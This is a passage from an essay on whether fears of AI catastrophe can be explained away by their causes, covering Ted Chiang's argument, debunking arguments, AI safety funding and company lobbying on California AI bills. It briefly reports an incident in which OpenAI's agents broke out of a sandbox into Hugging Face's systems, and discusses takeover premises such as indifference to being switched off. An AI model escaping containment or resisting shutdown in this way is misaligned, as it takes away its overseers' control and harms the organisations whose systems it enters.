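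Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only as a lens. That reading fits Chiang's later remark to the podcaster Ezra Klein, quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang*, that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about" capitalism. But in the 2017 essay Chiang also told readers which danger to worry about, writing that he was not worried about a superintelligent AI waking up and was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

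### When a resemblance is evidence of a cause

A resemblance is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that it would be less likely without borrowing. A teacher who finds the same correct answer in two exam papers has little reason to suspect copying, since both students may have worked it out, but has good reason if both papers misspell the same name in the same odd way. Similarly, the details of a scenario that suggest borrowing are the ones its logic does not require.

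The robots' leaflet in Čapek's *R.U.R.* is a detail of that kind, because a revolt of artificial workers doesn't need a manifesto. Chiang's parallels are less like this, because a philosopher could derive them without ever having met an entrepreneur. Single-minded pursuit of a goal, rapid growth, the removal of rivals and indifference to an off switch all follow from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal.

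The resemblance would count more heavily against the scenario if the feared machines courted investors or talked about disruption. Chiang adds that detail himself, in a joke about a superintelligence that pitches strawberry fields to an investor as a long overdue disruption of land use.

A defender of Chiang could make the more modest claim that, among the many conceivable futures with advanced AI, technologists may talk so much about this one because they are familiar with ruthless companies. That is plausible, but it would explain the attention the scenario gets and not the arguments for it.

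Critics can also test a proposed cause by looking at who holds the belief. If running or working for ruthless companies produces the fear, it should be more common among people who do so than among others. Alexander objects that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. The main ideas are older, since Good's intelligence explosion and Wiener's ruinous bottle factory both date from around 1960. Living under capitalism, as Good and Wiener did, cannot explain why some people have the fear and others lack it, because nearly everyone who wrote about dangerous machines lived under it, and so did nearly everyone who thought them harmless.

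Chiang uses Zuckerberg's calm about AI to reject the theory that the fear of AI is a deliberate distraction, but it also counts equally against the theory that technologists fear AI because they see themselves in it. If that theory were right, Zuckerberg, whose company's motto was "Move fast and break things", ought to have been among the first to recognize himself in the strawberry-picking AI.

More recent evidence points the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and a sixth from industry. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied, and the industry group had fewer than 20 members, so the gap between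 industry and academia may be chance. Still, the survey gives no sign that working in the industry makes people more afraid of these risks.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Compared with academics, industry leaders had about one and a half times the odds of reaching an optimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one. They also seemed less likely to reach a pessimistic one, though that result was weaker. The conclusions covered all kinds of AI risk, from job losses to deepfakes, and one podcast's guests are not a random sample. Chiang was also writing in 2017, about a few billionaires. Even so, his third step looks doubtful as a general account of who fears AI.

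### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

A critic might still establish the cause in some other case, perhaps by finding a diary in which an author admits basing a villainous AI on a former employer. The critic would then have to show that this origin bears on whether the AI is possible.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether it came from eyesight, an overactive imagination or a blow to the head. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from his painful skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Kahane argues, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find flaws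 in the reasons Marx gave.

Yet a belief's origin sometimes does matter. If a woman decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, because the coin flip has no connection with the truth. A debunking argument applies the same reasoning to beliefs with less obvious causes. In Kahane's account, it has a causal premise, that some process explains the belief, and an epistemic premise, that the process does not track the truth. To show that the belief has no justification at all, the debunker must also show that no independent support remains.

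Critics often supply less than each part requires. To debunk a belief, a cause must leave no room for processes that track the truth. It isn't enough for the cause to appear somewhere in the belief's history. If Einstein had been more musically talented, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this does not discredit relativity. Similarly, Marx's illness might only have drawn his attention to something he then found good reasons to believe.

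A cause that is unrelated to whether a belief is true would have produced the belief even if it were false. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. One can test a source for this by asking what it would have led people to believe if the facts had been different.

Nazi Germany introduced the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered bans, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The ban's origin makes no difference, because there is independent evidence that smoking causes cancer. Boudry contrasts this with the Ouija board, a board of letters on which a moving cup appears to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists have found that the participants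 unknowingly push the cup with tiny movements. Since the moving cup was the only evidence for the spirits, explaining it removes the reason to believe in them.

Even a successful debunking doesn't show that a belief is false. Klement points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes or no at random, is right half the time. A critic can infer from a belief's origin that it is false only if its source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. Klement's example of one is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe.

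### Debunking the fear of AI

People came to fear AI in different ways, so no single cause is likely to explain all their beliefs. It is much easier to explain away the fear of someone who got it entirely from the *Terminator* films than that of Good, who came to the subject by studying neural networks.

Many participants in the debate can also give reasons for their views. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. More premises don't make an argument better, and Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express may not be the reasoning that convinced them. Kahane distinguishes people who find good reasons for a belief they first held for bad ones from people who only produce excuses for it. A debunker has to show that the arguments about AI are excuses,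 which usually means examining the arguments.

It is also hard to tell whether the likely causes have any connection with the truth. Koçak and colleagues found that the odds of a pessimistic conclusion were almost one and a half times as high after the release of ChatGPT as before. That could be because guests were responding to what the system could do, which would give the cause some connection with the truth, or because they were responding to a wave of alarming headlines, which may have had very little.

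*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) raises the same difficulty. It polled people at a public lecture event at Harvard. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The audience had chosen to come, and its estimates were already high. The event probably caused the rise, but that alone doesn't discredit the higher estimates. A good argument would have raised them, though a gripping speaker with a bad argument might have too. A fairer test of the event's influence would give a similar audience an equally skilful talk about a danger that experts know to be imaginary. If estimates of that danger rose just as much, the rise at Harvard would be weak evidence about AI.

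Chiang proposes that the fear comes from experience of ruthless companies. That experience can teach people something true about how systems behave when they pursue a single measure, but little about how quickly machines will improve. A fear with this origin may be well founded in some parts and not others, so it makes more sense to debunk individual premises than whole scenarios.

Writers on AI risk offer independent arguments for the main steps in their story. The instrumental convergence thesis, for example, does not depend on how anybody feels about Facebook. Chiang offers independent arguments too. In his 2017 essay, he claims that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take any form with equal justification, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems no human can understand. One of Alexander's readers answered that a powerful enough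 mathematician might want the atoms in human bodies as material for a bigger brain. Chiang later wrote a *New Yorker* essay on the intelligence explosion. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that the idea becomes less plausible as people look harder at its hidden assumptions, an objection that does not depend on what technologists are like.

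Kahane thinks debunking arguments are strongest where people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. He was writing about moral beliefs, but the point also applies to parts of AI scenarios. One example is the assumption, which Ernest Davis criticised in Bostrom's work, that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. Nobody has measured how much power a machine far more intelligent than any human would gain, so people who put a number on it rely partly on what feels plausible, and decades of stories about unstoppable machines may well have shaped that feeling. Alexander argued that dismissing AI risk because of Silicon Valley's bad behaviour is like dismissing global warming because of Hollywood's, and that the second sounds worse only because people already know that global warming is real. This comparison is too generous to the later stages of a takeover scenario, for which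 there is no evidence as strong as the temperature records and carbon dioxide physics that climate scientists rely on.

### How much a popular story should move belief

Debunking arguments work better against the common claim that so many people, or so many experts, would not believe an AI scenario without good reason. Klement analyses arguments of this form, which conclude that a belief is true on the grounds that its truth best explains why people hold it. A critic can defeat such an argument, without committing a fallacy, by offering a better explanation of why people hold the belief. Kahane quotes a similar point from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that if we would all have had some attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified.

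Suppose a woman gives a disaster story a 10% chance of being true (a figure invented for illustration) before considering how popular it is. She then learns that it is popular. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely the story was to become popular if true, compared with how likely it was if false.

Imagine 1,000 disaster stories like this one, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. Suppose first that her culture loves such stories and spreads them almost regardless of the facts, so that 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones become popular. Then 90 of the 810 popular stories are true, or about 11%. Learning that a story is popular therefore barely raises the probability that it is true, which was already 10%.

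Now suppose that stories spread mainly when evidence supports them, so that 60% of the true ones become popular and only 10% of the false ones. Then 60 of the 150 popular stories are true, and she should raise her estimate from 10% to 40%.

| How such stories spread | Chance of becoming popular if true | Chance of becoming popular if false | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost regardless of the facts | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 11% |
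| Mainly when evidence supports them | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| More easily when they are false | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 6% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances. In the first case the ratio is 0.9 to 0.8, barely more than one, and in the second it is six to one. The story's popularity is therefore much weaker evidence in the first case, even though the story is more popular overall.

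Suppose the woman has assumed that stories spread because of evidence, and so gives this one a 40% probability. A critic convinces her that her culture would have spread it with or without evidence. She should lower her estimate to about 11%. The critic has removed the weight she gave to the story's popularity, but has given her no reason to go below the 10% she started with.

She should go lower only if popularity is a sign of falsehood, as in the last row. That could happen if, for example, governments quietly dealt with genuine dangers before anyone made films about them, so that films were only about imaginary ones. This is like the case of Klement's contrary teenager, and a critic would have to provide evidence for it.

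This protects the starting figure only if it did not come from the popular story. If the woman said 10% because she grew up with films about killer robots, the critic can ask what she would have said without them. Suppose she would have said 2%. If her culture spreads such stories almost regardless of the facts, their popularity would raise her belief only slightly above 2%.

Independent evidence can still raise her belief. Suppose she starts at 10%, gives the story's popularity little weight, which moves her to about 11%, and then learns of an experimental result that is three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. Her belief should rise to about 27%, and the critic's points about films don't affect that increase.

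The example also shows why a long list of believers can be weak evidence. Agreement among 100 experts is strong evidence if each examined the question separately, but if they all read the same book and found it persuasive, it is closer to a single piece of evidence about the book. Most lists of signatories fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Optimists and sceptics have causes too

The views of people who don't fear AI have causes too. In the sociology of science, David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh turned this observation into a rule. His strong programme of 1976 proposed that the study of knowledge should be causal, impartial between true and false beliefs, symmetrical and reflexive. The lecture slides *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism* quote the symmetry principle as "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". Reflexivity means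 that sociologists must be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

Bloor objected to historians who explained mistaken theories by politics or religion and correct ones by the evidence alone. Critics often took him to mean that all beliefs are equally good. When Briatte asked him about this in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor replied that the critics had confused equal validity with equal curiosity. He also called it completely indefensible to read the strong programme as a claim that evidence has no influence on scientists.

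If true beliefs have social causes too, finding a social cause for a belief does not show that it is false. A critic who attributes fear of AI to culture but calm about it to common sense breaks Bloor's rule that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Alexander mocks this asymmetry by remarking that a science-fiction writer was bound to see AI risk as science fiction.

Debunking arguments can also be made against optimistic scenarios. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) describes AI as possibly "the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created", and predicts that "infinitely patient and sympathetic" AI will make the world warmer. The firm invests in technology companies, and the AI it imagines has the qualities one would want in a product. By Chiang's method, this vision reflects the people who imagined it as much as the strawberry-picking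 AI does. That would be a poor reason to deny that patient AI tutors and medical chatbots could help people.

Sceptics' views can be explained away too. Field found that 63% of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Not knowing the arguments might explain their lack of concern, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to study it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through one fellowship programme, where participants would be expected to know the vocabulary. And the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could attribute those experts' fear to ignorance.

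Kahane advises people who debunk a belief to check whether a similar influence shaped their own. His example is the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests that many people's views on abortion and euthanasia are a residue of two thousand years of Christianity. Nietzsche would have said the same of Singer's own utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations, and that undermining one view does not establish its opposite. The woman in the probability example should therefore treat widespread calm about AI as she treats widespread alarm. If people would have stayed calm whether or not the danger was real, their calm gives her almost no evidence either way.

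A more direct approach is to assess the sceptics' arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does this for three arguments from the popular media, which it calls the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It sets out the premises and conclusion of each, then examines whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are true. It mentions several critics, including Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that the existing problems with AI deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Clegg's job might explain why he said this, but the method would be the same whoever made the claim.

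The podcast study suggests that much of the disagreement would remain if both sides stopped explaining each other's motives. Koçak and colleagues compared 7,477 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk and looked for where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned predictions, and only 11% concerned values. The researchers used language models to analyze public conversations, which may miss values that speakers did not mention, although they also had the models look for unstated premises.

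One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked for years at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who specializes in AI safety. A critic could use either man's job to try to discredit his views on AI risk. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems would contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI will eventually modify itself beyond anyone's control and that humanity would have no second chance.

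## Who produces the scenarios and what they gain from them

The interest claim is easier to check than the projection claim, because anyone can look up who funds research on AI disasters and how companies lobbied on bills meant to prevent them. It has three premises, which critics often assert together: companies and institutes gain from disaster scenarios, this gain explains why the scenarios spread, and their spread draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

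The claims that a group gains from a scenario of AI risk, that this gain is why the scenario is published, and that the scenario distracts people from other problems each need their own evidence. Umbrella makers gain from forecasts of rain, but newspapers don't print forecasts for that reason, and people who read the forecast still read the rest of the paper.

### What companies gain from alarm

O'Sullivan, who traced talk of superintelligence to the Cold War, focuses mainly on the present. He argues that company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI present themselves as reluctant guardians. They say the technology is dangerous but somebody will build it anyway, so a responsible company should build it first. O'Sullivan thinks this role helps them attract enormous investment, avoid regulation and keep decisions in a few hands. He also thinks safety teams give the companies moral cover, because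 routine regulation looks trivial next to research on preventing extinction.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead play up a future danger, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He adds that even the nuclear industry, which can cause real catastrophes, always played down its risks.

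One plausible reason alarm would be profitable in AI, when it never was for reactors, is that a reactor's capacity for disaster adds nothing to the value of its electricity, whereas a machine able to overpower civilisation could presumably also do a great deal of paid work, so a warning about AI can serve as an advertisement.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises something soon and fades when it doesn't arrive, from "deep hype", which lasts because its promise is too vast and distant for anyone to check. His example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Researchers do not agree on what the term means, yet in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, the largest funding round ever for a private technology start-up.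 He argues that hope and fear both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and he calls existential risk a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows pressing ones.

Belsunces Gonçalves draws on public statements by industry leaders. These show that the leaders express both fear and hope, but not which emotion, if either, persuaded investors. Several of the predictions he quotes have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it could come as early as 2026. Dated predictions can turn out to be wrong, which is a problem for a theory that nobody can check the industry's promises. But AGI is loosely defined, so companies can still argue afterwards about whether they succeeded.

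A better test would be whether companies that warn of disaster raise money more easily than similar companies that don't. Meta built large models even though none of its leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a company can do this without raising alarm. Some companies probably do gain from alarm, but that gain is hard to separate from what they earn by selling systems that work.

### Who pays for research on AI catastrophe

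Research institutes have a more obvious stake, because many exist to study the danger. Their largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

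Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that itself makes grants in the field, lists thirteen funders. These are the six largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
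| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Pools over a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |

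Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it adds up two whole funds. The thirteen funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting because they also give to one another. That is less than a twentieth of OpenAI's 2025 funding round. AI companies also pay for some outside safety research, but on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared just over $5 million from a fund run by this industry body.

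An institute that depends on these grants has an incentive to keep finding danger, because funders could cut its budget if it reported that the danger had passed. A cancer charity has the same incentive, but it can cite death rates, and no comparable data exist for human extinction.

Future funding may instead favor less alarming scenarios, because donors whose wealth consists of AI shares have some reason to play the danger down. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion annually across all causes. Most of this money depends on the two companies listing their shares.

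TNW also illustrates what is at stake with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If AI share prices fell, funding for such investigations could shrink just when outsiders had most reason to want them.

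Coefficient has tried to limit its conflict of interest. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient said it would by default donate any shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants would not affect its wealth. This addresses Coefficient's interest in AI companies, but its grantees still have an interest in the danger remaining urgent.

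### How the gain could explain the spread

Profit cannot explain why people first thought of the takeover scenario, because Wiener and Good made the main arguments around 1960, and Altman, Elon Musk and others did not found OpenAI until 2015. Critics also start the field's history early. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* begins with Wiener's warning about the dominance of machines. But profit could still explain why the scenario spread, since an old idea can go unnoticed for decades until somebody pays to promote it.

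*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows its online forums, chooses a career on its advice, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers that other members have posted. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her career is also shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

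Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They study it through its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Many members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on their study to raise concerns that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and that a close-knit group may come to think alike.

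Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that MATS, a research training programme in the network, accepts 4–7% of applicants and that over 80% of its former trainees now work full-time in AI safety and security. They make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

In this account, nobody has to lie, because funders choose people who already take the danger seriously, and those people train others and later sit on the committees that choose the next group. A sceptic with equally good arguments would find fewer jobs. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of superintelligence spreads because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power". Kayser-Bril also thinks a secret agreement among company heads is unlikely, and suggests that they noticed how well the story worked.

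The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter whose writer rejects the fear of superintelligence, argues that the people who spread that fear believe what they say. The writer asks why Altman held no shares in OpenAI at the time if he only wanted to get rich, and why academics signed the extinction statement if the motive was only business. The writer thinks this sincerity makes them more dangerous, because true believers are harder to argue with than liars.

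Selection of this kind would supply part of a debunking argument. A funded community would train researchers, publish papers and award prizes whether or not the danger were real, so its size and confidence are poor evidence of the danger. But this doesn't apply to everyone who came to fear AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had spent decades building neural networks before he left Google in May 2023 to warn about them.

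The timing also limits how much the money can explain. The idea reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023, but most of the growth in Coefficient's giving came after that. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from the summer of 2026, noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Earlier grants may still have helped the idea spread. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to the community in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt late that year, so the community lost one of its richest backers a few months before the idea reached a mass audience.

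### What companies did when legislators acted

If companies promote disaster scenarios for gain, this should show in how they respond when a legislature writes those scenarios into law. California tried to do so in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and pay for a yearly outside audit from 2026, and would have faced greater liability for damage if their plans were poor.

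| Company | 2023 extinction statement | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its head signed | Opposed it and wanted federal rules instead |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind signed | Raised concerns in a letter to the bill's sponsor |
| Meta | No leader signed | Objected that it would make California unfavourable to AI |
| Anthropic | Its head signed | First withheld support, then gave it with reservations after amendments |

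The response to SB 1047 fits badly with the suspicion that companies want rules in order to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would affect large developers while largely exempting smaller ones. If the suspicion were right, the large developers should have welcomed the bill, but ThePrint reported that most technology companies building AI had balked at it. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto on the grounds that the requirements were premature, and Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

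A different suspicion, that companies like to talk about distant danger because talk restricts them less than rules do, fits better, at least for OpenAI. Altman warned the US Senate about AI in May 2023 and publicly called for regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) marked its letter to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, "OPPOSE". The company argued that national security was a federal matter and that the bill could drive firms out of California. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* quotes Wiener's answer that the bill asked large companies to do "what they’ve already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. He added that Congress had yet to act. OpenAI's position is still consistent with sincere fear, since a company can fear AI and think a particular bill is badly written. But it is also what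 one would expect of a company that wanted the prestige of warning about AI without being regulated.

Anthropic's record can also be read either way. In its first letter, Anthropic did not support the bill "in its current form". After legislators dropped a proposed regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The safety plans in the bill resembled the one Anthropic already had, and a company that already follows a rule spends less to comply with it than a careless competitor does.

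The pattern repeated in 2025 with SB 53, a milder Californian bill that required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other leading companies already followed. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* notes that legislators had by then removed the compulsory outside audits that companies disliked. Andreessen Horowitz and two industry groups opposed even this version, but Newsom signed it in September 2025.

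Employees who resign over safety provide a different kind of evidence, because they give up a salary and often shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, and William Saunders left OpenAI because they had lost confidence that it would develop AI safely. Their departure is good evidence that they were sincere, though not that they were right. They also accused the company of using scare tactics against the bill SB 1047. Some who leave over safety stay in the industry. Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

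Two events in the autumn of 2026 added to this mixed record. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had been the company most willing to accept regulation, but the rules it drafted were fairly lenient. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

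On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such an agreement could protect the leading companies, but it could also hold back the product that makes OpenAI so valuable. It will be easier to judge their motives if the companies have to choose between a limit and a release. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, because he thought companies could easily game it.

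### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Kayser-Bril and O'Sullivan both argue that warnings about the future crowd out concern about the present. O'Sullivan's examples include warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks, and the people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He argues that such people get overlooked when the conversation turns to the end of humanity.

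Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

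Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

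Participants in the first experiment then rated whether AI would cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question mixed up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

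| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
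| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without this correction, three or four of the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance would appear to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, although only one rise was clearly more than noise. The exception was the impact of immediate harm in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the significance threshold. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. A supporter of the distraction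 claim could reasonably ask for another attempt to replicate the drop, but the results as a whole are against the claim.

In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

These experiments measured what people said shortly after reading five headlines. By February 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments could detect only the effect of a little more. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the findings are evidence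 against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Budgets and laws

An informal tally from late 2023 used data from outside the laboratory to check whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Its compiler works in AI governance and leans towards those who worry about existential risk, so the choice of measures deserves some suspicion. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations were mostly as common during and after that spring's wave of extinction warnings as before it, and the researchers gained Twitter followers faster. A statistical model of the search data linked interest in existential risk to slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics it showed no clear effect,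 and it could not rule out other causes.

Grants to the League grew as well. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain the same month, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

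That $200 million is small beside the $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026, but the gap does not show that one cause took money from the other. That would have happened only if donors would otherwise have paid for work on biased algorithms or working conditions. The largest donor's other interests are mainly global health and farm animals, so if AI safety has drawn any of Moskovitz and Tuna's money away from other causes, that money would more likely have gone to malaria than to work on facial recognition.

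The evidence from law is more contested. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strongest obligations for the largest models, and that Britain set up a government taskforce focused on extreme risks. He grants that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Biden's order also covered fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive".

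Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 may be the critics' best documentary evidence. In it, the company urged the state to "maintain a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use the law for unrelated goals. If legislators have time for only one AI bill, asking for it to cover only catastrophes amounts to asking them to leave present harms alone, though Anthropic may simply have wanted a clear law.

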